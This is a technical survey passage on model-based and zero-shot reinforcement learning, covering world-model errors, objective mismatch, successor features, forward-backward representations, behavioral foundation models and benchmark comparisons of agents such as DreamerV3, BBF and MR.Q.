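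*Dream to Remember* (2026) describes a robot-learning method that attaches a separate reward head to a frozen world model for each task. Each head is a small classifier that learns from demonstrations to recognize success in the model's latent states, and its output is used as the reward in imagined rollouts. The researchers didn't train a reward head for a second world model because that model wasn't accurate enough to train a policy in.

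### Where the old model is wrong

In the proof behind WAKER, Rigter and colleagues showed that an old model only needs accurate dynamics in the situations that two policies lead to, the best possible policy for the new reward and the policy that looks best in the model. Errors along the first policy's path can make the agent miss a good plan, and errors along the second's can make it follow a bad one. Nobody knows either path before the reward is given.

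Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, investigated where such errors occur. They built a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, and trained a 350-million-parameter model similar to Dreamer 4 on 200 of them. They use "hallucination" for predictions that look plausible but depart from what would really happen, and they found three kinds:

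- The encoder and decoder misrepresent the scene before the model predicts anything. For example, they may replace the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from training.
- The model largely ignores the agent's action.
- A long prediction drifts into impossible events, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

All three occurred mostly in situations with little training data. Hansen and Wang also found three warning signals that they could compute from the model itself, such as how much its predictions varied between random seeds. The absolute correlation between each signal and the quality of the model's predictions was about 0.80.

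Two changes reduced the errors. The first was to sample the training data equally by task instead of by frame, so that long Atari games no longer dominated it. This improved prediction without any new data. The second was to finetune the model on 50 newly collected episodes from each of 10 unfamiliar tasks. The table shows how different sources of data affected prediction and control. Prediction quality is relative to repeating the last frame, and the task score runs from 0 to 1.

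| Data for finetuning | Prediction quality (decibels) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| No actions | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 | 0.390 |

The curiosity method used one of the warning signals as its exploration reward. It reached about 90% of the score obtained with expert data, without an expert, which supports exploring where the model is weak.

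Random actions greatly improved prediction but lowered the task score. One possible reason is that the planner starts its search from actions proposed by a policy trained by imitation, which may have learned to copy the random actions. The score also depends on the reward head, and each average covers only three episodes per task, so the study is better evidence about prediction than about control.

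Hansen and Wang also tested whether reward gradients, the error signals from the reward head, change the dynamics. They trained the same model for 30,000 more steps, once with reward gradients reaching the dynamics and once without any reward. Prediction quality did not differ significantly (3.14 decibels with reward gradients and 3.01 without). This fits their view that data coverage matters most and agrees with the earlier Dreamer experiments in which blocking the reward signal made little difference. But the test covered a short period at the end of training and used the original tasks, so it doesn't show whether reward gradients make it harder to swap rewards later.

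Rebalancing the training data may not improve planning in regions with little data. In a block-pushing task, Cheung and He's planner succeeded 80% of the time when the block started in such a region, and every time when it started in a well-covered one. Raising the share of rare positions in the training sample from 27% to 44% made no detectable difference to planning.

### Why better prediction may not improve control

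Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The model learns to predict accurately, but the agent's aim is to earn reward, and better predictions don't guarantee more reward.

To demonstrate this, they took a model that had let a planner score 176 at balancing a pole on a cart. They then searched for changes to the model's last layer that would lower the score without making its predictions less accurate overall. The score fell to 98 because the changed model made a small error at an important moment, even though its average prediction accuracy, as measured, slightly improved.

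That was a deliberate search for a bad model, but ordinary training can also improve prediction without improving control. When Cheung and He continued training their block-pushing model, the first pass through the data cut its prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90% to 94%. Four more passes cut the error by a further 11% but had no clear effect on planning. In a navigation task, the error fell by 93% while the success rate fell by 0.7 percentage points, which is well within the noise.

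Smolyanskiy and Shock saw a more serious failure with the lunar lander. In one training run, the planner's average return peaked at 153 and later collapsed, although the model's predictions kept improving. Other runs with the same data and settings did not collapse. None of the 108 statistics they calculated from the models and stored data reliably predicted which runs would collapse, so an engineer who wants to reuse an old model probably has to test it in the real environment.

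Training agents to predict can also improve their task performance even when their predictions are poor. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), agents received a reward for predicting the next state correctly. When the researchers replaced the correct states with mismatched ones, the agents' predictions became much worse, but they still did substantially better at their tasks than agents without this training.

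Lambert and colleagues' own remedy was to give more weight to training data near the best trajectory. This helped when data was scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 46 papers with proposed solutions and divided them into four groups:

- Distribution correction adjusts for differences between the training data and the situations the current policy meets.
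- Control as inference treats learning the model and choosing actions as a single statistical problem.
- Value equivalence trains the model to give correct values, as MuZero does.
- Differentiable planning sends the error signal from the task back through the planner into the model.

Many of these solutions use the current reward or policy to decide which predictions matter. That makes sense for a single task, but it makes the model less task-agnostic and may make the next swap harder. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by training the model on predictions several steps ahead, which is how a planner will use them, and leaving the value function out of the loss.

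### How an actor exploits the model

Optimization makes prediction errors more harmful, because training pushes the actor toward whatever earns the most reward in the model, even if it is impossible in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them in the opposite order. The paper proves that, for any set of policies that can vary continuously, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or gives them all the same value.

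The ranking depends on the reward, so a model can be safe for one task and exploitable for another, like the corridor model that confuses the rooms. But some reversals are too small to matter. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper derives a safe horizon, within which no reversal can exceed ε in both the predicted and the real returns:

$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

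Here δ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. The guarantee holds if 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead, is at most H. With ε = 1 and δ = 1%, the safe horizon H is 11, which allows a discount factor of 0.9. With δ = 5%, H falls to about 5.5, and the discount factor can be at most about 0.82.

Swapping the reward changes the policy abruptly, which makes it more likely to exploit the model's errors. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. Some systems therefore keep updating the model with the new policy's experience. Training longer in a frozen model can lower the agent's score, as it did in Craftax.

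The usual defense is pessimism, or penalizing the actor for going where the model is uncertain. But after the reward is swapped, the new task may require going to those places. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes repairing the model instead, by asking people which of two imagined trajectories is more realistic. Asking which trajectory does the task better could reinforce the model's error, because someone might prefer one that reaches the goal quickly by passing through a wall.

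In tests on 10 by 10 mazes, 1,600 simulated answers to questions focused on the model's most uncertain predictions raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%. Without that focus, the same number of answers raised it to 93.2%. Because this feedback is about whether predictions are realistic, not whether the agent succeeds at a task, the repaired model should also be more useful for later rewards.

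### Restricting what the reward head can read

Neurosymbolic world models tackle the reward head itself. This is the design in which Tamassia and colleagues compute the reward by formula from a few named properties, so the head can't use the rest of the latent state. Because the model is uncertain about these properties, it averages the formula's results over its estimates:

$$p(r \mid h, z) = \sum_s p(r \mid s)\, p(s \mid h, z)$$

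Here s stands for the named properties, h and z are the two parts of Dreamer's latent state, and p(r | s) is the formula an engineer replaces in a swap.

Suppose the named property in the corridor is the agent's location, and the model gives a 90% chance that the agent is in the red room and a 10% chance that it is in the blue one. The expected reward is 1 under task A and 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, under task B. Neither calculation requires labeling old experience or training a new head. But if the only named property were whether the agent is in a room, no formula using it could express task B, which rewards the two rooms differently.

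How accurately the model estimates the properties also matters. The 75.6% success rate for tree search came from models trained with the true values at every step. When the true values were provided only in certain places, such as the centers of rooms, the rate fell to 69.6%. Even with a perfect simulator, the search failed on about a fifth of the problems, so the search itself accounted for much of the remaining difficulty.

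The averages combine very different results. In the larger of two 3D environments, the agent with full information solved 89% of the easy problems, 11% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Training a new actor and critic in imagination worked better for distant goals.

If training never includes the properties' true values, the model can learn properties that predict the old reward but don't represent what the engineer intended. For example, the "coordinates" might only distinguish the old goal from everywhere else, so a formula for a new goal would reward the wrong places. Partial information carries a similar risk, because the model may too readily classify unfamiliar states as one of the few locations it has learned to identify. Tamassia and colleagues discourage this by penalizing overconfident estimates.

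## Can an agent take new rewards without a world model?

An agent can take new rewards without a model that predicts the next state. It can instead store predictions of where particular policies lead and combine them with each new reward. On simulated robot tasks, the best of these methods reach about 60% to 85% of the score of an agent trained on each reward separately, and they choose actions much faster than a planner does. The drawback is that what they learn about the environment is tied to the policies they learned it with.

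### Predicting features instead of rewards

In 1993, Peter Dayan proposed describing a state by how often an agent that starts there and follows a fixed policy can expect to visit each state, with later visits counting for less. This description, the successor representation, contains no rewards. Multiplying the expected visits to each state by the reward there and summing the results gives the policy's value for any reward function.

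Most environments have far too many states to list. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of states with a short list of features, φ, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them. An agent can then learn the expected future total of each feature, which they called the successor features, ψ:

$$r = \phi^\top w, \qquad \psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\phi_1 + \gamma \phi_2 + \gamma^2 \phi_3 + \dots\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

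Here φ₁ is the list of feature values on the next step, and Q is the return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. The agent learns ψ the way it would learn an ordinary value function, with features in place of the reward. To set a new task, an engineer only has to supply new weights, w, or fit them to examples of the new reward.

### Two stored policies in the corridor

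Suppose the corridor agent has two features, one that equals 1 when it enters the red room and one that equals 1 when it enters the blue room. It has stored successor features for two policies, "always left" and "always right". The table shows its predictions from cell 3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Task C is new and gives a reward of −1 for entering either room.

| First move | Policy afterwards | Red | Blue | Task A: weights (1, 1) | Task B: weights (1, −1) | Task C: weights (−1, −1) |
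|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Always left | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Left | Always right | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| Right | Always left | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.66 |
| Right | Always right | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The agent takes the first move of the best row, then repeats the calculation in the next cell. Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement:

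$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w$$

They proved that if the stored predictions are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy. It can be better than all of them. In task A, for example, the agent follows the best policy, going left from cells 1 and 2 and right from cells 3 and 4, although neither stored policy does this.

This is even clearer in Task C. Both stored policies always end in a room, but the best row in cell 3 sends the agent right, and the best row in cell 4 sends it back left. The agent therefore paces between the two cells forever and gets a return of 0, the best possible, although it predicted −0.66.

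The result depends on which policies the agent has stored. Suppose it has stored only "always right", and the red room is worth 1 and the blue room 0.5. From cell 3, it predicts a return of 0.45 for going right and 0.36 for going left, so it goes to the blue room. Going left to the red room would have returned 0.81, but the stored predictions don't cover taking several steps left in a row. A planner with the transition table would have found that route.

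Barreto and colleagues also bounded how much return the agent can lose, compared with the best policy for a new task:

$$\text{loss} \leq \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left( \phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \varepsilon \right)$$

Here w_j are the weights of the tasks the agent has already solved, φ_max is the largest size of the feature vector, and ε is the error in the stored values. The agent should do well if it has solved a similar task. But the bound is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.9, exact predictions, features of size 1 and a nearest solved task 0.1 away, the possible loss is 2, which is the whole range of returns in the corridor.

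In the first experiment, an agent moved through four rooms collecting objects, and the value of each type of object changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, an older method that reused past policies earned roughly twice the average return of ordinary Q-learning, and successor features earned more than twice the average return of that older method. Successor features worked about as well when the agent had to learn the features from the first 20 tasks.

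In a second experiment, a simulated arm trained on 4 target positions also improved at reaching 8 others. The researchers had supplied the distance to each of the 12 targets as a feature, which weakens the evidence for generalization. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), showed that some guarantees still hold when the features can't express the new reward exactly. But a person or a learning method still has to choose features relevant to future tasks.

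### Turning a reward into a task vector

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed the need to choose features by hand. Their method learns two networks, a forward network F and a backward network B, each of which outputs a list of d numbers. Training adjusts them so that their product approximates the discounted number of future visits to a state s′:

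$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

Here ρ is how common each state is in the training data, and z is a list of d numbers that selects one policy from a family. F summarizes where an action leads under that policy, and B summarizes how the agent can reach a state. Training needs no rewards. It picks values of z at random and compares the predictions for each step of stored experience with those for the next step.

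When a reward function arrives, the engineer applies it to a sample of stored states, multiplies each state's B by its reward, and averages the results. This gives the task vector, and the agent then follows the policy that the vector selects:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[ r(s)\, B(s) \right], \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

To reach a single state, the agent uses B for that state as its task vector. Adding two such vectors makes it go to the nearer of the two goals, and subtracting one makes it avoid that state. In Touati and Ollivier's tests, an agent in the Atari game Ms. Pacman reached a goal while avoiding positions they had ruled out only after training.

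This process does not update any network's weights. As with Plan2Explore, though, someone must be able to score old experience, and the data must cover the situations the new task requires.

### What the task vector leaves out

If the two networks were perfect, the selected policy would be the best one for any reward. But Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that this requires a task vector with at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action. The corridor has six states and two actions, so its task vector would need at least 12. A reward function for the corridor is also a list of 12 numbers, so an exact task vector doesn't compress the reward. In an environment with continuous states, an exact vector would be infinitely long.

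With fewer dimensions, the representation can't capture some rewards. For example, if B is the same for the red and blue rooms, the task vector can't encode a preference between them, much as when MuZero's model merges the rooms. Zheng and colleagues proved that for any representation with too few dimensions, the error in predicted returns can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

In practice, compression mostly blurs fine detail. The method favors long-range patterns, such as which part of a maze a state is in. With 25 dimensions, Touati and Ollivier's agent often stopped right next to its goal in a small gridworld, but it did so less with more dimensions. About 100 dimensions were enough for navigation in Ms. Pacman, but there Touati and Ollivier let B depend only on the character's position. This makes it possible to represent any reward based on position but rules out rewards based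 on anything else.

Compression works very well for some families of tasks. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, point out that on a ring with any number of states, two features (the sine and cosine of the position) are enough to reach every state optimally. By contrast, an agent's coordinates in a maze describe its state perfectly but are useless as successor features for reaching a goal, because no weighted sum of them peaks at a point in the middle of the maze. A good latent state for a world model may therefore be a poor set of successor features.

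Training is also difficult because the policies depend on F, while F predicts the results of those policies. Zheng and colleagues avoided this circular dependence by learning predictions for only one fixed policy, the one that collected the data, and then improving on it once for each new reward. Across 10 sets of control tasks, this simpler version scored 24% higher on average than the full method. One improvement step doesn't generally give the best policy, as the agent that stored only "always right" shows, so the gain suggests that unstable training had greatly lowered the full method's scores.

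### Tests on stored data

Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with ten versions of successor features on 13 tasks across a maze and three simulated robots. All but one of the methods learned from the same three sets of exploration data. They were then given 10,000 reward samples for each robot task, and the goal's position for each maze task.

Forward-backward representations averaged 81% of the score of TD3, a model-free algorithm trained on the same data with the task's reward, and reached 85% on the best dataset. The best version of successor features averaged 74%, and most other versions did well on some tasks and badly on others. Plan2Explore did about as well relative to Dreamer, a harder standard because Dreamer collected its own data for each task.

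These environments were small and deterministic. Touati and colleagues also note that this approach has a lot to learn because it summarizes the long-term future under a wide range of policies, while a world model only has to learn single-step transitions, which don't depend on the policy.

### Behavioral foundation models

Researchers have since scaled the method to humanoid bodies. They call the resulting systems behavioral foundation models, a term that *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) traces to earlier work on imitating demonstrations with the same kind of prediction. One pretrained policy can accept a reward, a target pose or a motion to copy, because each can be turned into a task vector.

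*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati et al., 2025) introduced Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated humanoid with 23 moving body parts. Unguided exploration mostly makes such a body flail, so Meta Motivo's training adds a second signal that rewards movements resembling those in 29 hours of human motion capture. The table shows average returns on 45 rewards.

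| Method | Average return | What it does for each new reward |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 249.7 | Trains from scratch |
| Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters | 179.9 | Computes a task vector |
| Planning in the true simulator | 178.5 | Searches at every step |
| Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | 151.7 | Computes a task vector |
| Diffuser, a learned trajectory model | 85.3 | Plans with the model |

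The smaller Meta Motivo model averaged 61% of TD3's return per task, and the larger one averaged 72%. Planning with a learned dynamics model did so badly that Tirinzoni and colleagues left it out of their main results. Planning in the true simulator beat the smaller Meta Motivo by about 18%, but a 300-step episode took at least 30 minutes, compared with 12 seconds for Meta Motivo, including about 10 seconds to compute the task vector.

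Meta Motivo's behavior was more useful than its returns suggest. Fifty people compared videos of Meta Motivo and TD3 and judged that the two completed the reward tasks about equally often. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. However, Meta Motivo struggles with movements on the ground because they are rare in its motion data, and it can't navigate or handle objects because it senses only its own body.

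Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, put this method on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They trained the agent in simulation while varying friction, masses and sensor noise, so that it would work in the real world. In simulation, this agent did 2.5% worse at copying motions than one with perfect information and no variation, 10.7% worse at reaching poses, and 25.9% worse at maximizing rewards. The drop was largest for rewards partly because the task vector comes from a random sample of stored states, and some samples gave a poor policy.

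The real robot walked at commanded speeds, crouched, sat and raised its arms. It combined some of these movements when Li and colleagues added the rewards together. They report these results mainly as demonstrations, without success rates.

In another test, the robot had to stand on one leg with a 4 kg weight attached to its torso. With the original task vector, it lost its balance within 5 seconds. After a search for a better vector, it stood for more than 15 seconds with the same network weights. The best vector for much the same aim changed when the load was added, so the vector has to do more than specify an objective.

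Both systems turn a task into joint movements. *OMG* (2026), which generates motions from language or audio, treats both systems as working close to this low level of control and leaves the choice of movement to a separate component.

### When does planning do better?

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025), Sobal, Zhang and colleagues compared six methods on 23 datasets for moving a dot through simple mazes. Their own method, PLDM, trains a world model to predict latent states without using rewards, then plans by searching for actions that bring the predicted latent state close to the goal's.

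Four of the others learn goal-conditioned policies, which take a goal state as input. The sixth, HILP, is a zero-shot method related to successor features. It learns a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between states, and a policy that can move in any direction through that space. Sobal and colleagues did not test forward-backward representations.

In the main environment, the agent has to go through a door from one room to another. The table shows success rates with 3 million steps of good data and with 3 million steps in which no trajectory passes through the door.

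| Method | Type | Good data | No trajectories through the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| HILP | Zero-shot | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | Goal-conditioned | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | Goal-conditioned | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | Goal-conditioned | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | Goal-conditioned | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM | Planning with a world model | 79.6% | 34.4% |

With plenty of good data, planning did worst. Sobal and colleagues suggest that the other methods benefit from seeing skillful routes, while a world model learns only what each step does. The second column is more surprising, because combining pieces of separate trajectories is supposed to be a strength of planning. HILP used its latent space to get between the two rooms every time, while the planner failed about two times in three. The planner's lead over HIQL is too small to be reliable with three runs.

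The planner did better when data was scarce or poor:

- With only a few thousand steps of data, it still succeeded almost half the time, the best result of any method. HILP needed more data than the rest.
- With trajectories of 16 steps, when the longest routes take about 90, the goal-conditioned methods failed while HILP and the planner still worked.
- With data from random movement, HILP and the planner again held up best.

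Sobal and colleagues then changed the task from reaching a state to avoiding a pursuer. They adapted the planner just by reversing the sign of its score, and HILP by reversing the direction of movement. The planner escaped more often than HILP and kept a greater distance. The goal-conditioned methods couldn't attempt this task because they can only be given a state to reach. However, fleeing is a very simple change of objective, so this result is weak evidence about arbitrary rewards.

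Planning had its clearest advantage in new mazes. All six methods solved a single fixed maze at least 97% of the time, but after training on as few as five layouts, only the planner reliably solved unseen ones. This is probably because walls block movement the same way in every maze, while the best route differs. The planner's network also keeps a spatial map of the maze and applies the same small filters everywhere, which may explain some of the advantage.

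Planning took 13.4 seconds per episode, about 100 times longer than the 0.12 seconds for a typical goal-conditioned policy. The mazes are also very easy to predict. On Meta Motivo's humanoid, where prediction is much harder, planning with a learned model failed at every kind of task. These results favor planning when the dynamics are simple and either the data is limited or the layout changes, and stored policies when the dynamics are complex and the environment stays the same.

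### Does a separate objective need an explicit world model?

An agent can take new rewards without a world model. Successor features keep the reward in a set of weights, and forward-backward representations keep it in a task vector. With either method, an engineer can change the objective without the retraining that Dreamer needs.

Unlike stored predictions, an explicit world model keeps the environment's dynamics separate from the agent's behavior. If someone builds a wall between cells 1 and 2 of the corridor, two of the eight entries in the transition table change: moving left from cell 2 and moving right from cell 1. But 8 of the 16 stored predictions for "always left" and "always right" become wrong, because every prediction that involves crossing the wall has to change. In a longer corridor, the table would still need only two corrections, while the number of wrong predictions would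 grow with the corridor's length.

The corridor agent with one stored policy had a related problem. Its predictions were accurate and its objective had separate weights, but it still chose the wrong room because it had learned about only one way of behaving. So finding a replaceable objective in an agent doesn't show that the rest of the agent is a neutral description of its environment. In Meta Motivo, for example, the rest includes a strong preference for moving like a person. Whether such an agent must also contain an implicit world model is a separate question, which theorists have tried to answer for capable agents in general.

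## How do agents with world models compare with end-to-end model-free agents?

Neither type of agent is consistently better on a single task. DreamerV3 beats strong model-free agents at Minecraft and at Atari with a moderate amount of data. On robot control, newer model-free agents match or beat it, often by using the prediction losses that train world models. World models have their clearest advantage when one environment has many tasks, because the agent only has to explore the environment once.

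Which kind of agent does better depends on whether they are compared by score on one task with little data, by score on one task with plenty of data and computing power, or by the total data and computing power needed for many tasks. In nearly all published comparisons, the world model also learned from the task's own data and reward, so its better results are not evidence that a task-agnostic model would outperform a model-free agent.

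### DreamerV3's results on single tasks

Hafner and colleagues compared DreamerV3 with model-free agents on eight benchmarks. The table covers six of them, and all agents in the same row used the same number of steps.

| Benchmark and measure | Steps | DreamerV3 | Model-free agents | DreamerV3's parameters and GPU days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, return | 100 million | 9.1 | IMPALA 7.1, Rainbow 6.3, PPO 5.1 | 200 million, 8.9 |
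| DMLab, 30 tasks in 3D mazes, human = 100 | 100 million | 71.4 | PPO 35.9, IMPALA 31.0 | 200 million, 2.9 |
| Atari, 57 games, median, human = 100 | 200 million | 830 | PPO 180 | 200 million, 7.7 |
| Procgen, 16 games, normalized | 50 million | 66.0 | PPG 64.9, PPO 42.8 | 200 million, 16.1 |
| Control from images, 20 tasks, maximum 1,000 | 1 million | 786 | DrQ-v2 705, PPO 206 | 12 million, 0.1 |
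| Control from joint readings, 18 tasks, maximum 1,000 | 500,000 | 754 | D4PG 733, PPO 215 | 12 million, 0.3 |

DreamerV3's best-matched comparison is with PPO. Both agents trained on a single A100 GPU with largely fixed settings, and DreamerV3 scored much higher on every benchmark. But PPO needs a lot of experience, so it is a weak baseline when data is limited. DreamerV3's lead over agents designed for a particular benchmark was often small. On Procgen, it was about one point, based on a single training run.

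DreamerV3's most impressive win over model-free agents is in Minecraft. Hafner and colleagues tuned IMPALA and Rainbow for Minecraft themselves because nobody had published working results for the game. Every DreamerV3 agent found at least one diamond during training, and none of the model-free agents did. By the end of training, though, DreamerV3 still found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes.

A world model doesn't automatically make an agent good at exploring. On a set of small tests of exploration, DreamerV3 scored 0.01 out of 1, while Bootstrapped DQN, a model-free agent, scored 0.68.

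In all these experiments, DreamerV3 collected its data by pursuing the reward it was scored on. The results show that learning a world model is a good way to learn a task, but not how well the same model would work for a different task. The same limitation applies to the benchmark results of MuZero, EfficientZero and TD-MPC2.

### Learning Atari games in two hours

Atari 100k is a common test of learning from little data. The agent gets 100,000 decisions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. EfficientZero, which plans with a learned model, was the first agent to reach human level on it. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) then introduced BBF, a model-free agent that did about as well.

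BBF learns the value of each action and picks the highest, as DQN does, but with a much larger network. Enlarging the network alone made scores collapse in SR-SPR, the agent BBF was based on. To benefit from the extra size, BBF partly resets its weights at regular intervals and penalizes large weights. After each reset, it gradually uses fewer steps of real reward in its value targets and raises the discount factor, to shift from learning quickly to learning accurately.

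The table shows how many A100 GPU hours several agents use per game. The figures for the agents with world models are from Hafner and colleagues, who converted them from different hardware.

| Agent | Has a world model? | Result on Atari 100k | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | No | Above human level | 5 |
| SR-SPR | No | About half of BBF's score | 6 |
| EfficientZero | Yes, for tree search | Similar to BBF | 14 |
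| IRIS | Yes, for imagination training | Below BBF | 84 |
| DreamerV3 | Yes, for imagination training | Below BBF | About 2 |

"Human level" here refers to the average of the middle half of all runs, so BBF is still worse than people at some games. The comparison with EfficientZero isn't fully matched, because EfficientZero used higher-resolution images and reset levels early. But BBF had a large advantage over DreamerV3. A version of BBF that used less compute outscored the early 2023 DreamerV3 after 50,000 decisions, half as many as DreamerV3 used.

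Agents with world models don't always need more computing time than model-free agents. DreamerV3, for example, used less than BBF, which is model-free. Computing time depends heavily on how the agent uses the model and how often it updates its networks.

BBF and EfficientZero both train their networks to predict their own future latent states, using nearly identical losses. According to *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), this prediction task helps BBF develop richer representations earlier in training. When Schwarzer and colleagues removed the loss, BBF's score fell substantially. Only EfficientZero uses its predictions to choose actions, by searching through them before it acts.

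### MR.Q: prediction without planning

BBF's results suggest that a world model might help mainly as a training signal. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with MR.Q, an agent that learns to predict what happens next but never plans or trains on imagined experience.

MR.Q first encodes the state, then combines the result with an action. From that combined code, a single linear layer predicts the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode ends:

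$$z_s = f(s), \qquad z_{sa} = g(z_s, a), \qquad (\hat{z}_{s'}, \hat{r}, \hat{d}) = z_{sa}^\top m$$

During training, MR.Q starts from a stored state and repeats this prediction for five steps, using the actions it actually took. It then compares the predictions with what happened:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{5} \left( \mathcal{L}_{\text{dynamics}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \right)$$

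The target for the next latent state comes from an older copy of the encoder, which helps prevent the collapse to a constant code.

The critic takes the state-action code and the actor takes the state code. Both learn from real stored experience in the usual model-free way, and their losses don't train the encoder. The reward therefore affects MR.Q's latent state only through immediate-reward prediction and the data. In that respect, the latent state is less tied to the task than MuZero's, even though MR.Q is the model-free agent.

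MR.Q has the parts of a world model, including a reward predictor that an engineer could replace. But its actor chooses its actions, so the actor and critic would have to learn again after a reward swap. Fujimoto and colleagues didn't test such a swap.

#### Why prediction might help a value function

The design starts from a mathematical result about linear models. Suppose the value of an action is a weighted sum of the numbers in its code, with weights w. A model-free agent can learn w directly by adjusting each value toward the reward plus the discounted value of the next step. A model-based agent can instead fit a matrix W that predicts the next code and weights w_r that predict the reward, then add up the predicted rewards:

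$$w = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t W^t w_r$$

Fujimoto and colleagues showed that, for a fixed policy, model-based and model-free methods converge to the same weights. For example, an agent in the corridor might always move right and get a reward of 1 for entering the blue room. From cell 3, the model predicts a reward of 0 now and 1 on the next step, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the value of cell 3 is 0.9. The model-free agent learns that moving right from cell 4 is worth 1, and multiplies that by 0.9 to get the value of cell 3. Both agents get the same value, but only the model-based agent stores the reward weights, w_r, separately. If the reward for entering the blue room changes to −1, the model-based agent can change w_r and recalculate the value.

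A state encoding that makes the reward and the next state's encoding easy to predict should therefore also make values easy to learn. This argument inspired MR.Q, but it doesn't fully explain why the agent works. Fujimoto and colleagues found that MR.Q lost its entire score on one benchmark when it followed the linear theory closely. The working version uses a nonlinear critic and predicts the next state without assuming which action the policy will take there.

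#### MR.Q's scores

The table compares MR.Q with two world-model agents and the strongest other model-free agent on each benchmark. The last column is an estimate of MR.Q's score without its prediction losses. It is based on the average drop that Fujimoto and colleagues measured when they trained the encoder together with the critic instead.

| Benchmark and measure | Steps | MR.Q | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 | Other model-free | MR.Q without prediction losses |
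|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym locomotion, 5 tasks, TD3 = 1 | 1 million | 1.46 | 1.04 | 0.76 | TD7, 1.57 | 0.90 |
| Control from joint readings, 28 tasks | 1 million | 835 | 783 | 530 | TD7, 566 | 645 |
| Control from images, 28 tasks | 1 million | 602 | 492 | 463 | DrQ-v2, 510 | 530 |
| Atari, human = 1 | 10 million | 2.54 | – | 3.74 | Rainbow, 1.08 | – |

The agents in each row trained for the same number of environment steps, but their networks differed in size. On Atari, DreamerV3 had 40 times as many parameters as MR.Q. TD7, the only model-free agent to beat MR.Q in the table, also learns a representation by predicting the next state.

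Without its prediction losses, MR.Q would fall behind TD-MPC2 on Gym and on control from joint readings, so those losses account for its lead there. On control from images, it would still be slightly ahead, so other design choices must also matter. MR.Q doesn't seem to need long predictions for control. Predicting one step ahead instead of five hardly changed its control scores, although it made its Atari scores clearly worse.

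DreamerV3's low average score for joint readings comes largely from seven tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids. It averaged 8 out of 1,000 on these tasks, while TD-MPC2 averaged 465 and the model-free MR.Q averaged 723. Two world-model agents can therefore differ more from each other than the better one differs from a model-free agent.

DreamerV3's scores also differ between two papers. Fujimoto and colleagues ran its published code for the control tasks. On the 20 image tasks that appear in both papers, their runs averaged 639, while Hafner and colleagues reported 786. DrQ-v2 averages 705 on these tasks in both papers, so the conditions appear to match. MR.Q averaged 817, far above the rerun but only slightly above the original result.

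#### Is planning unnecessary?

MR.Q reaches these scores without planning, but planning might still improve them. Testing this would require adding planning to MR.Q and changing nothing else. Hamrick and colleagues restricted MuZero's search, and its scores fell a long way. But MuZero, unlike MR.Q, depends on planning during training because it uses search to produce its training targets.

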